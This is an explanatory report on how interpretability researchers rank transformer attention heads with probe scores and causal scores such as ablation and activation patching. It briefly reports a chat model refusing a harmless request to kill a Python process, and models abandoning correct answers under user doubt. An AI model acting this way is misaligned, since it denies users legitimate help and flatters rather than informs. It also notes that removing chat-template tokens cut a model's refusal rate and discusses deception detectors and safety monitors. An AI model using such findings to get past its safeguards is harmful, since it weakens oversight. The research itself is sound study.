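# Probe Scores and Causal Scores for Attention Heads: Why the Rankings Differ and What Each Shows

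## What is an attention head, and why do researchers rank heads?

An attention head is a small computing unit inside a transformer, the neural network design that most large language models use. A large model contains hundreds or thousands of heads. Each collects information from earlier words in a text and carries it to a later position, where the model can use it to predict what comes next. Researchers who want to know how a model comes to refuse a request or state a falsehood often start by scoring every head for its connection with that behaviour, then study the highest-ranked heads.

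Researchers commonly use two kinds of score to rank heads. A probe score measures how well a simple classifier can predict a label, such as "this request is harmful", from the numbers a head computes. A causal score measures how much the model's behaviour changes when a researcher deletes those numbers or swaps in others. The two scores often put different heads at the top, so a researcher who relies on a single ranking may draw the wrong conclusion about what the heads do.

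### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Research on heads usually follows the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

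A layer consists of an attention part, with several heads that run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that processes each token position separately. So only the heads move information between positions. For example, when a user asks "How can I kill a Python process?", the model begins its reply from the last position of the prompt, and any information it has there about "kill" or "Python" came through attention heads.

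### What a head computes

For each position, a head multiplies the stream at that position and at every earlier one by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a short "value" vector for each. It takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to get a vector as long as the stream, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights come from a separate calculation, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, compares the query with each key by dot product, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The matrices that determine how much a head draws on each position are therefore separate from those that determine what information it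 takes from them.

At a single token position, the whole update for one layer is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h}\, a^{l,h}$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $x_{l+1}$ is the stream leaving it, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The vector $a^{l,h}$ is the weighted average that head $h$ computes, and $W_O^{l,h}$ is that head's output matrix. $\mathrm{MLP}_l$ is the vector that the MLP adds, which it computes after the heads have made their additions and so can depend on them. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part uses it. In this report, "head output" means $a^{l,h}$, before the multiplication by $W_O$. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) works at the same point, but its equation omits the MLP term and writes $Q$ for $W_O$.

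The most obvious reason to rank heads is that models have too many to study each one in depth. LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of the early work on heads used, has 32 layers of 32 heads and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). That makes 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers at every token position. Larger models have more. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) scored all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B.

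Heads are also convenient to rank because the equation adds their outputs together, so a researcher can delete one head's term without changing the other heads in the same layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026) stress this modularity in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The deletion does change the stream that later layers read, which complicates matters. A head's vector can affect the reply directly, as part of the final sum from which the model scores the next token, or indirectly, when later heads and MLPs read it. But the design doesn't guarantee that it will have much effect by either route. As Elhage and colleagues note, heads write to small subspaces of the stream and can easily write to separate ones that do not interact. A head could therefore add a clear signal about harm that hardly any later component uses.

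### Three things that "behaviour" can mean

When researchers link a head to refusal or truthfulness, they may be referring to any of three things. The first is a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. The second is a property of the output, such as whether the model refused or lied. The third is a variable inside the model that connects the two, such as one that changes with how harmful a request is and in turn affects whether the model refuses.

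The question about the Python process shows why the difference matters. To "kill" a process is to stop a running program, so the request is harmless. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), researchers gave it to a version of LLaMA-2-7B that they had fine-tuned (trained further) in the standard way, and the model declined to help with "illegal or harmful activities". They then fine-tuned the model to reflect on a request before answering it, and it explained how to stop the process. The question and its correct input label, "harmless", stayed the same, but the output label changed from "refused" to "answered". A classifier that predicts the input label perfectly would still be wrong about the refusal.

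The opposite mismatch, in which a model does not refuse a harmful request, is easy to produce. Chat models receive each request inside a template that adds a few special tokens after the user's words. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed those tokens in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

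Such cases are rare in ordinary test data. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so a researcher who trains a classifier on this data cannot tell whether it detects harm or refusal. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Llama-3-8B that refused at different rates. Out of 520 harmful requests, the base version refused 224, a version they fine-tuned on fixed refusal phrases refused 315, and one they fine-tuned on explained, request-specific refusals refused 352. Linear classifiers applied to the model's internal state just before the reply distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones with about 99.7% accuracy in all three versions, so the signal they used did not track the differences in refusal. That signal may not have been harm either, because all the harmful prompts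 came from one dataset and all the benign ones from another. Zhang and colleagues warn that the classifiers could have relied on topic or phrasing.

Truthfulness raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each paired with a ready-made answer, and labelled the 5,918 pairs by whether the answer was true. These input labels describe the text the model read and don't show what the model would have answered itself. A false answer is also not always a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish mere error from knowingly stating a falsehood, and both from strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

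To label a lie, a researcher therefore has to find out what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked a model multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept only those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. It then added a hint that pressed the model towards a different answer, and counted a switch as deceptive. The label depends on the model's earlier answers, not on whether they were correct. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. The second answer is then honest, and methods like this one may mislabel it as deceptive.

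The internal variable is the hardest of the three to identify because it can't be observed in the text. Researchers also disagree about what would count as finding it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a demanding standard from recent philosophical work, under which something inside a model represents X only if it helps cause the model's X-related behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. By that standard, a classifier that detects harm from a head's output has identified only a candidate for a representation of harm.

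### What the rankings are for

Researchers put head rankings to work in four ways, and these do not all ask the same thing of a head.

Monitoring means reading a model's internal activity while it runs and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. A ranking can help the designer of a monitor decide which heads to read. A head is useful for monitoring if its output reliably carries the right information, whether or not the head causes anything. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which detects unsafe requests from the model's own internal representation of harm. It did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model built for this task, or better. Latent Guard reads the residual stream, where the contributions of many heads are already mixed. A classifier's label may not match what it detects, however. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models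 despite Rotation* (2026) reports that classifiers for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, as the Python question does.

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activity during generation to change what it writes. Li and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA-7B by probe accuracy, chose the top few, and shifted the output of each in the direction associated with true answers. They left the other heads alone to disturb the model as little as possible. Other researchers choose heads for steering by a causal score. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) steered a model on simple word tasks, such as giving an antonym, by adding up the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects and inserting the total into the residual stream.

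Researchers sometimes rank heads to decide which ones to remove. An engineer who wants a smaller model may remove the lowest-ranked heads. Kadem and Zheng describe an early experiment in which Michel and colleagues deleted the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. A researcher may also want to suppress an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic output, by disabling the heads that produce it. Both uses require knowing how removing a head changes the model's behaviour, which a probe score does not measure.

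The last use of rankings is to explain which parts of a model cause a behaviour. *Representations in Motion* (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time and recorded the change in the model's answer. Most heads had little or no effect, but a handful in the middle layers had a large one. Replacing a few of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect, while replacing as many randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. A result like this lets researchers concentrate on a few heads out of hundreds.

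The choice of score matters for these purposes because a head can be at the top of one list and absent from the other. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B in two ways. The causal ranking measured how far each head's output raised the probability of the correct answer when they inserted it into a scrambled prompt. The other ranking measured how consistently a head's output reflected a concept, such as "antonym", across English prompts, prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Like a probe score, this second score concerns what a head's output encodes, though it involves no classifier. The two top-twenty lists had no head in common. Two lists of twenty drawn at random from 5,120 heads would usually have none in common either, so knowing the top heads in one ranking did not help predict the top heads in the other. Depth does not explain the difference,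 since both scores were highest in similar layers.

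## What does a head's probe score measure?

A head's probe score measures how well a linear classifier, called a probe, can predict a label from the head's output. A researcher runs the language model on labelled texts, records the head's output for each one, and trains the probe on these outputs and labels. The score is usually the share of new texts that the probe labels correctly. Training the probe does not change the language model, and the model's replies do not affect the score unless the researcher uses them as labels.

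### The probing stage of Inference-Time Intervention

Many later studies copy the procedure Li and colleagues used in 2023. They drew 5,918 question-answer pairs from the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which average 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers each. For example, if the question is what happens if you smash a mirror, a pair with the answer "nothing in particular happens" counts as true, and one with the answer that you get seven years of bad luck would count as false.

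Li and colleagues fed each pair to LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token. Only there can a head draw on the whole question and the whole answer. They put four-fifths of the pairs, chosen at random, into a training set and the rest into a validation set, then fitted one logistic regression per head:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot a^{l,h})$$

Here $a^{l,h}$ is the head's output, a list of 128 numbers; $\theta$ is a list of trained weights, one for each of those numbers; and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "true" when $p$ is above 0.5. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by the accuracy of these predictions on the validation set.

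The best head, number 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Many heads in every layer did no better than chance. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) similarly found that only a small subset of heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B scored high, mostly in the middle layers. They used a different label, which was whether the model abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt.

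Li and colleagues also joined the outputs of all 1,024 heads into one vector of 131,072 numbers and trained a single probe on it. Its accuracy was 84.4%, 1.1 points above the best head's, or about 13 more correct pairs out of roughly 1,184. If the heads carried separate evidence about truth, combining them should have helped far more. A majority vote of eleven heads, each right 75% of the time with independent errors, would be right about 97% of the time. The small gain suggests that the high-scoring heads mostly carry the same information and fail on the same pairs. This is plausible because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream.

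Another possible explanation is that the joint probe failed to use information that was there, because it had 131,072 weights to fit from about 4,700 training pairs. This is less likely because accuracy hardly changed when Li and colleagues first compressed the inputs with principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many numbers to fewer. If the heads share the information, a head can rank first without holding anything that the others lack.

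### How far luck can lift the best head

Among 1,024 probes, some will do well by luck, and a ranking puts those at the top. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that no head carries any information, that true and false pairs are equally common, and that every probe is in effect guessing. Over $n$ independent validation pairs, the accuracy of a guessing probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. So the best useless head should score about

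$$0.5 + 3.25\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

One-fifth of 5,918 is about 1,184 pairs. The standard deviation is then 1.45 points, and the best useless head scores about 55%.

The pairs are not independent, though. About seven share each question, and the true answers to a question may be little more than rewordings of one another, so a probe that gets one right will tend to get the others right too. At worst, the validation set is worth only about 163 observations, one per question. The standard deviation then rises to 3.9 points, and the best useless head scores about 63%.

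Neither figure comes close to 83.3%, so luck can't explain the top head's score, though it could explain a score of 60%. Luck also makes the exact order near the top unreliable. For a head with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points if all the pairs are independent and 3.1 points if only the questions are, so heads a point or two apart could easily change places on a new sample.

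Li and colleagues had even less data when they chose heads for steering. They set aside half the questions for testing and used one-fifth of the other half for validation, or about 82 questions. With 82 independent observations, the best of 1,024 useless heads would score about 68% by chance. All these figures are somewhat too high if the heads resemble one another, because 1,024 similar heads offer fewer than 1,024 separate chances of a lucky score.

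### Scores from class averages

Some researchers compare averages instead of training a classifier. The class mean difference for a head is

$$\delta = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

where $\bar{a}_{+}$ is the head's average output on positive examples, such as true answers, and $\bar{a}_{-}$ is its average on negative ones. The direction of $\delta$ shows which way the output moves between the classes, and its length shows how far.

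Probe accuracy depends on this distance and also on how much the output varies within each class. In the simplest case, the two classes are equally common and form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread. The best accuracy that any linear classifier can reach is then

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the square root is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. By this formula, 83.3% corresponds to averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart. The clouds would still overlap a good deal, and Li and colleagues did see heavy overlap when they plotted the outputs of their best head.

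A probe's weights and the class mean difference $\delta$ may point in different directions at the same head, because a tilted boundary can separate the classes better when their clouds are stretched. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the procedure on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and warn that the estimate of $\delta$ could be very noisy at heads with low probe accuracy.

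Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranks heads by the length of the mean difference after the output projection:

$$w^{l,h} = \lVert W_O^{l,h}(\bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}) \rVert$$

The write-norm score measures how much the vector that the head adds to the residual stream changes, on average, between the two classes. It needs no classifier and takes little compute to calculate for every head at once. It doesn't measure what the model then does, so it belongs with the probe scores rather than the causal ones.

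The write-norm score and the probe score can rank heads very differently. Suppose one head's average output differs by 0.1 between the classes along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class. A linear probe on it would be right more than 99% of the time. Another head's average output differs by 5, but with a standard deviation of 10, and a probe on it would be right about 60% of the time. If the output projection leaves lengths unchanged, the second head's write-norm is 50 times larger. Pandey found an extreme case of this sensitivity to scale in Gemma-3-27B, where heads in the first layer had output norms about 100 times larger than those elsewhere and dominated the ranking. Pandey left that model out of the head-by-head analysis.

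### What can inflate a score

Unequal classes are the simplest problem. TruthfulQA has 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that always answers "false" is right about 56% of the time, and a head whose probe scores 56% may carry no information about whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues give 50% as the baseline. A researcher can avoid the problem by balancing the classes or by reporting the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however unequal the classes are.

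Surface cues are harder to remove. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well TruthfulQA's true and false answers can be separated without a language model. They used a newer version of the benchmark, which has 790 questions with one true and one false answer each, and computed six features of each answer's text related to negation, hedging and length. A logistic regression on these features, without the question, was right 68.9% of the time. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation helps because the true answer to a question about a superstition, such as the mirror question, is often that nothing happens.

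A head whose output reflects only whether the answer contains a "no" could therefore score well above chance. Li and colleagues used a larger set of answers, so 68.9% is not an exact baseline for their 83.3%, but it is more than halfway from 50% to that score. Namjoo and colleagues also cite Chandak and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a small language model to pick the true answer without seeing the question and reached 83% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may reflect real knowledge, since certain false answers can be recognised without the question.

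A probe can also exploit where in a text a vector comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers trained new probes after shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks every other link between state and label. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected something besides position.

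Reading every text at its last token, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this for heads. The last token comes later in a longer answer, and the token itself may be a clue to the label. Wang and Veitch put an unrelated random question after each answer and read the heads at the end of the question. The final words then don't depend on the label, but the answer's length still might.

### Control tasks and selectivity

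A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the model's vectors do not represent the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe succeeds only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

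$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the larger one could have reached much of its score by memorising, which is a good reason to keep head probes linear.

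Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises. A ranking of heads could change in the same way, and the truthfulness rankings described above all use plain validation accuracy.

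*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the same formula and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That inference is too strong for truthfulness. Random labels have no connection with negation, so a probe that detects only negation would fail the control task and its selectivity would be high. Control tasks of this kind guard against memorising but not against surface cues. Memorising is also a smaller danger for a probe with 128 weights that is tested on new question-answer pairs. If every pair received its own random label, no probe could learn anything in training that helped in validation, and control accuracy would be near 50%. A useful control has to attach its random labels to something that recurs in both sets, such as words in ELMo's case or token positions in a chain of reasoning.

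*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises Hewitt and Liang's control task for always giving "love" the same tag, when the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on the control is then to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the model's vectors. A probe does worse on this measure if it needs a complicated rule or many examples to reach its accuracy, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe's settings to get a meaningful result.

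### Do the same heads come out on top again?

The published rankings change less between samples than they would if they were mostly noise. When Pandey split the data for Qwen2.5-32B in half, the write-norm scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.87. Between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the correlation was about 0.99 in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B. The top group still varied somewhat, as only 57 of the 72 highest-ranked heads for false statements in Llama-3.3-70B were the same on both datasets. Because both datasets consist of factual questions, comparing them is a fairly mild test of stability.

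Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested whether the ranking of heads stays similar when a developer trains the model further. They gave each head a "Truth Score", a probe's validation accuracy at separating correct answers from hallucinated ones when the model also has a relevant passage or image. They compared Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with descendants that developers had built by adding image input. When the probing data were closely matched, the scores of parent and descendant had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers probed parent and descendant on different datasets, one with text and the other with images, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. The correlations between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, were only 0.04 to 0.08.

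Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to the weights. By their measure, the attention weights of Vicuna-7B differed from those of its descendants by about 0.03 on average, and from Mistral's by about 1.01. This explanation is plausible, so a researcher may be able to probe a base model once and reuse the ranking for models built on it. The near-zero figure for Mistral is weaker evidence than it seems, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their matrices would not change what the model computes, so head 18 in one model has no reason to match head 18 in a separately trained model.

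It is less clear that these scores measure truthfulness, or even that each one describes a single head. Much of the probing used HaluEval, a benchmark in which the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues' six text features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973. The descendants may therefore inherit, in large part, heads that respond to answer length. The correlations across different datasets suggest that length is not the only factor, but these are also the weaker correlations. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues write that they took the vectors after the output projection and then cut them into head-sized pieces. The projection mixes the layer's heads together, so a piece may not correspond to any one head. The scores of related models could still agree despite both problems, because length is as stable a property of a dataset as truth is.

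### What a high score shows

A high probe score shows that a linear classifier can extract the label from a head's output, or at least something correlated with the label in the test data. Genadi and colleagues interpret their scores similarly, as a sign that the output contains information predictive of the behaviour. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no linear rule can use, or only in the combined output of several heads. The researcher adds the classifier, and the model may have nothing like it. Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at giving them. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one and random guessing gets half the pairs right.

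## What does a head's causal score measure?

As a formula, a head's causal score is

$$C^{l,h} = M(\text{run with } a^{l,h} \text{ replaced}) - M(\text{unaltered run})$$

where $M$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. To use the formula, a researcher has to decide what to put in place of the output, which prompts to run, and what $M$ should be. Researchers make these choices differently, so a single model can have several causal rankings, and they don't always agree.

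### Deleting a head's output

The simplest method is zero ablation, in which the researcher sets the head's output to zero and runs the prompt again. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give very different results for the same head. Suppose that, along the one direction that affects later layers, a head's output averages 10.2 on true statements and 9.8 on false ones. For a typical true statement, zero ablation shifts the output by 10.2, mean ablation by 0.2, and resampling from a typical false statement by 0.4. Most of what zero ablation removes is a constant unrelated to truth, but losing it may still disrupt the model badly. This head could therefore rank near the top by zero ablation and near the bottom by mean ablation.

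Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a head's output. Zero ablation can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation always carries this risk. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, note that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes severely damages a model's ability to write coherently. When that happens, a fall in accuracy reveals little about how the model answers a particular question.

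### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching gives the researcher more control, because the replacement comes from a prompt that differs from the original in a chosen way. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in", heads that carry the identity of the landmark will have an effect. If it comes from an Italian version of the same sentence, heads that carry the language will have an effect instead. A head that signals only that the sentence is about a location should score near zero in both tests, even if the model can't answer without it.

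Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Patching a corrupted output into a clean run is called noising, a form of resampling ablation. Patching a clean output into a corrupted run is called denoising.

| Intervention | Prompt the model reads | Replacement for the head's output | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | The behaviour needs something in the output |
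| Mean ablation | Clean | The head's average output | The behaviour needs something in the output that varies between prompts |
| Noising | Clean | The head's output on the corrupted prompt | The behaviour needs what differs between the two prompts (necessity) |
| Denoising | Corrupted | The head's output on the clean prompt | The clean output is enough to restore the behaviour (sufficiency) |

A head can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron in a later MLP responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt is a pair of random words. Noising the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. Denoising the head doesn't restore the completion, because the corrupted run now has "Nobel" at the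 right position but still lacks "Peace". The head would therefore rank near the top by noising but near the bottom by denoising.

If two heads are duplicates, so that either can supply the same piece of information, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies it. Denoising either one, however, restores the behaviour.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the rest of the model is still present, and so is everything the two prompts have in common. A clean output from a late layer contains the results of the clean processing before it. In the Nobel example, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the neuron depends on the head. Denoising can therefore give higher scores to late components that pass on what earlier ones computed.

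Path patching separates a head's direct effect from its effect through later components. Ordinary patching sends the head's new output to every later component, while path patching sends it to only one and gives the rest the original output. Suppose a head directly adds 1.5 to the model's score for the right answer, and a later head that reads this output adds another 0.5. Ordinary patching gives a total effect of 2.0, and path patching from the first head to the final sum gives 1.5. A head that affects the score only through later heads would have no direct effect, but it could still come first in a ranking by total effect.

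### The average indirect effect on an antonym prompt

A widely used causal score for heads is the average indirect effect, a form of denoising from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know which heads carry information about a task that the model has to infer from examples. A clean antonym prompt might read "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", with "small" as the correct next word. They corrupted such prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:", so that the examples no longer show what the task is.

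For one head and one corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, the causal indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a^{l,h} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a^{l,h} := \bar{a}^{l,h}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $y$ given $\tilde{p}$. The vector $\bar{a}^{l,h}_t$ is the head's average output at the last token over many clean prompts for task $t$. The symbol $:=$ means that this average replaces the head's own output.

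To run this on the example, a researcher first averages the head's output over clean antonym prompts. The researcher then gives the model the shuffled prompt and reads off the probability of "small", which might be 0.05. Finally, the researcher repeats the run with the average in place of the head's output. If the probability of "small" is now 0.11, the head's effect on this prompt is $0.11 - 0.05 = 0.06$. (These probabilities are invented.)

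The average indirect effect is the mean over all the corrupted prompts for a task, and then over all the tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a^{l,h}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|}\sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a^{l,h} \mid \tilde{p})$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks and $\tilde{P}_t$ is the set of corrupted prompts for task $t$. Averaging over tasks favours general-purpose heads. A head with an effect of 0.06 on antonyms and none on five other tasks would have an AIE of only 0.01.

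Todd and colleagues scored all 448 heads of GPT-J and took the ten with the highest average indirect effect (AIE). For each task, they summed the ten heads' average outputs into one vector, then inserted it into the residual stream on prompts with no examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. This is good evidence that the heads' combined output is often sufficient to make the model do a task.

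Shuffling only partly corrupted the prompts. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of them correctly with no intervention, perhaps because it could guess some tasks from the words alone. When the model already gives the right answer a high probability, no head can raise it by much, so such prompts contribute little to any head's score.

### Estimating every head's effect at once

Full patching is expensive because it needs a separate run for each head on each prompt. For the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B and 200 prompts, that is more than a million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus:

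$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIE}} = \left(\bar{a}^{l,h}_t - a^{l,h}(\tilde{p})\right)^{\top} \nabla_{a^{l,h}} f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The part in brackets is the change that patching would make to the head's output. The gradient $\nabla$ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes for a small change in each number of that output. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, so 200 prompts need only a few hundred passes.

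The bracket in the formula, averaged over prompts, is the class mean difference $\delta$ between clean and corrupted prompts, which links this score to the scores based on class averages. The gradient adds information about the model's sensitivity, so even a very large difference contributes nothing to the score if it lies in a direction that does not affect the answer.

The estimate is exact only if the effect grows linearly. Suppose the patch in the antonym example adds 0.85 to the logit of "small" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) and leaves the other logits alone. At a probability of 0.05, the slope is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ per unit of logit, so the estimate is about 0.04. The true effect is 0.06, because the slope increases as the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

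Pinier and colleagues checked how much such errors matter by running both methods on Llama-3.1-70B with the same prompts. The effect sizes matched closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983. The two methods had 95% of their top 20 heads in common, 90% of their top 50, and 91% of their top 150. But the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.60.

The gap probably arises because a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. The large effects dominate a Pearson correlation, while a Spearman correlation gives every head's rank equal weight, including the ranks of thousands of heads whose order may be mostly noise. Attribution patching therefore seems good for finding the top heads, at least in the one model where Pinier and colleagues tested it, but poor for ordering the rest. If two versions of the same causal score have a rank correlation of only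 0.60 over all heads, a weak correlation between a causal score and a probe score is hard to interpret without looking at the top of each list.

### When ablation and patching choose different heads

Attribution patching approximates full patching, so the two should largely agree. Ablation and denoising test different things, and a study of a much smaller model shows how much their results can differ. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables of numbers instead of words. The version studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that combine information across columns. In one task, the model had to predict $y = a \cdot b + c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$.

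Under ablation, Head 2 in layer 0 was by far the most important head. Removing it changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any head not numbered 2. Under patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, Head 2 had its largest effect in layer 6, at 0.228 standard deviations. Head 0 in layer 13 had an equally large effect.

"Head 2" is a position number that recurs in every layer. Head 2 in layer 0 and Head 2 in layer 6 have separate weights, so they are different heads in the sense used here, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head whose necessity and "restorability" peak at different layers. The two methods therefore disagree about which head ranks first. One possible explanation, as in the Nobel example, is that a clean output in layer 0 is essential but of little use when the rest of the run is corrupted, whereas a clean output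 in layer 6 already contains the results of earlier processing.

The result may not generalise. On a second task, predicting the square of the sum of 50 numbers, ablating Head 2 had the largest effect in layer 16. Patching a clean output into some late heads moved the prediction further from the clean one, by up to 25.5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions. Gupta and colleagues used only these two artificial datasets, and heads in a language model may behave differently. The case does show that ablation and patching can identify different top heads in the same model and task.

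### Why a group can matter when its members do not

Most causal scores test one head at a time, so heads that do the same job can each get a low score. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components are redundant, removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Later components may also partly make up for a missing head (self-repair), which lowers its score.

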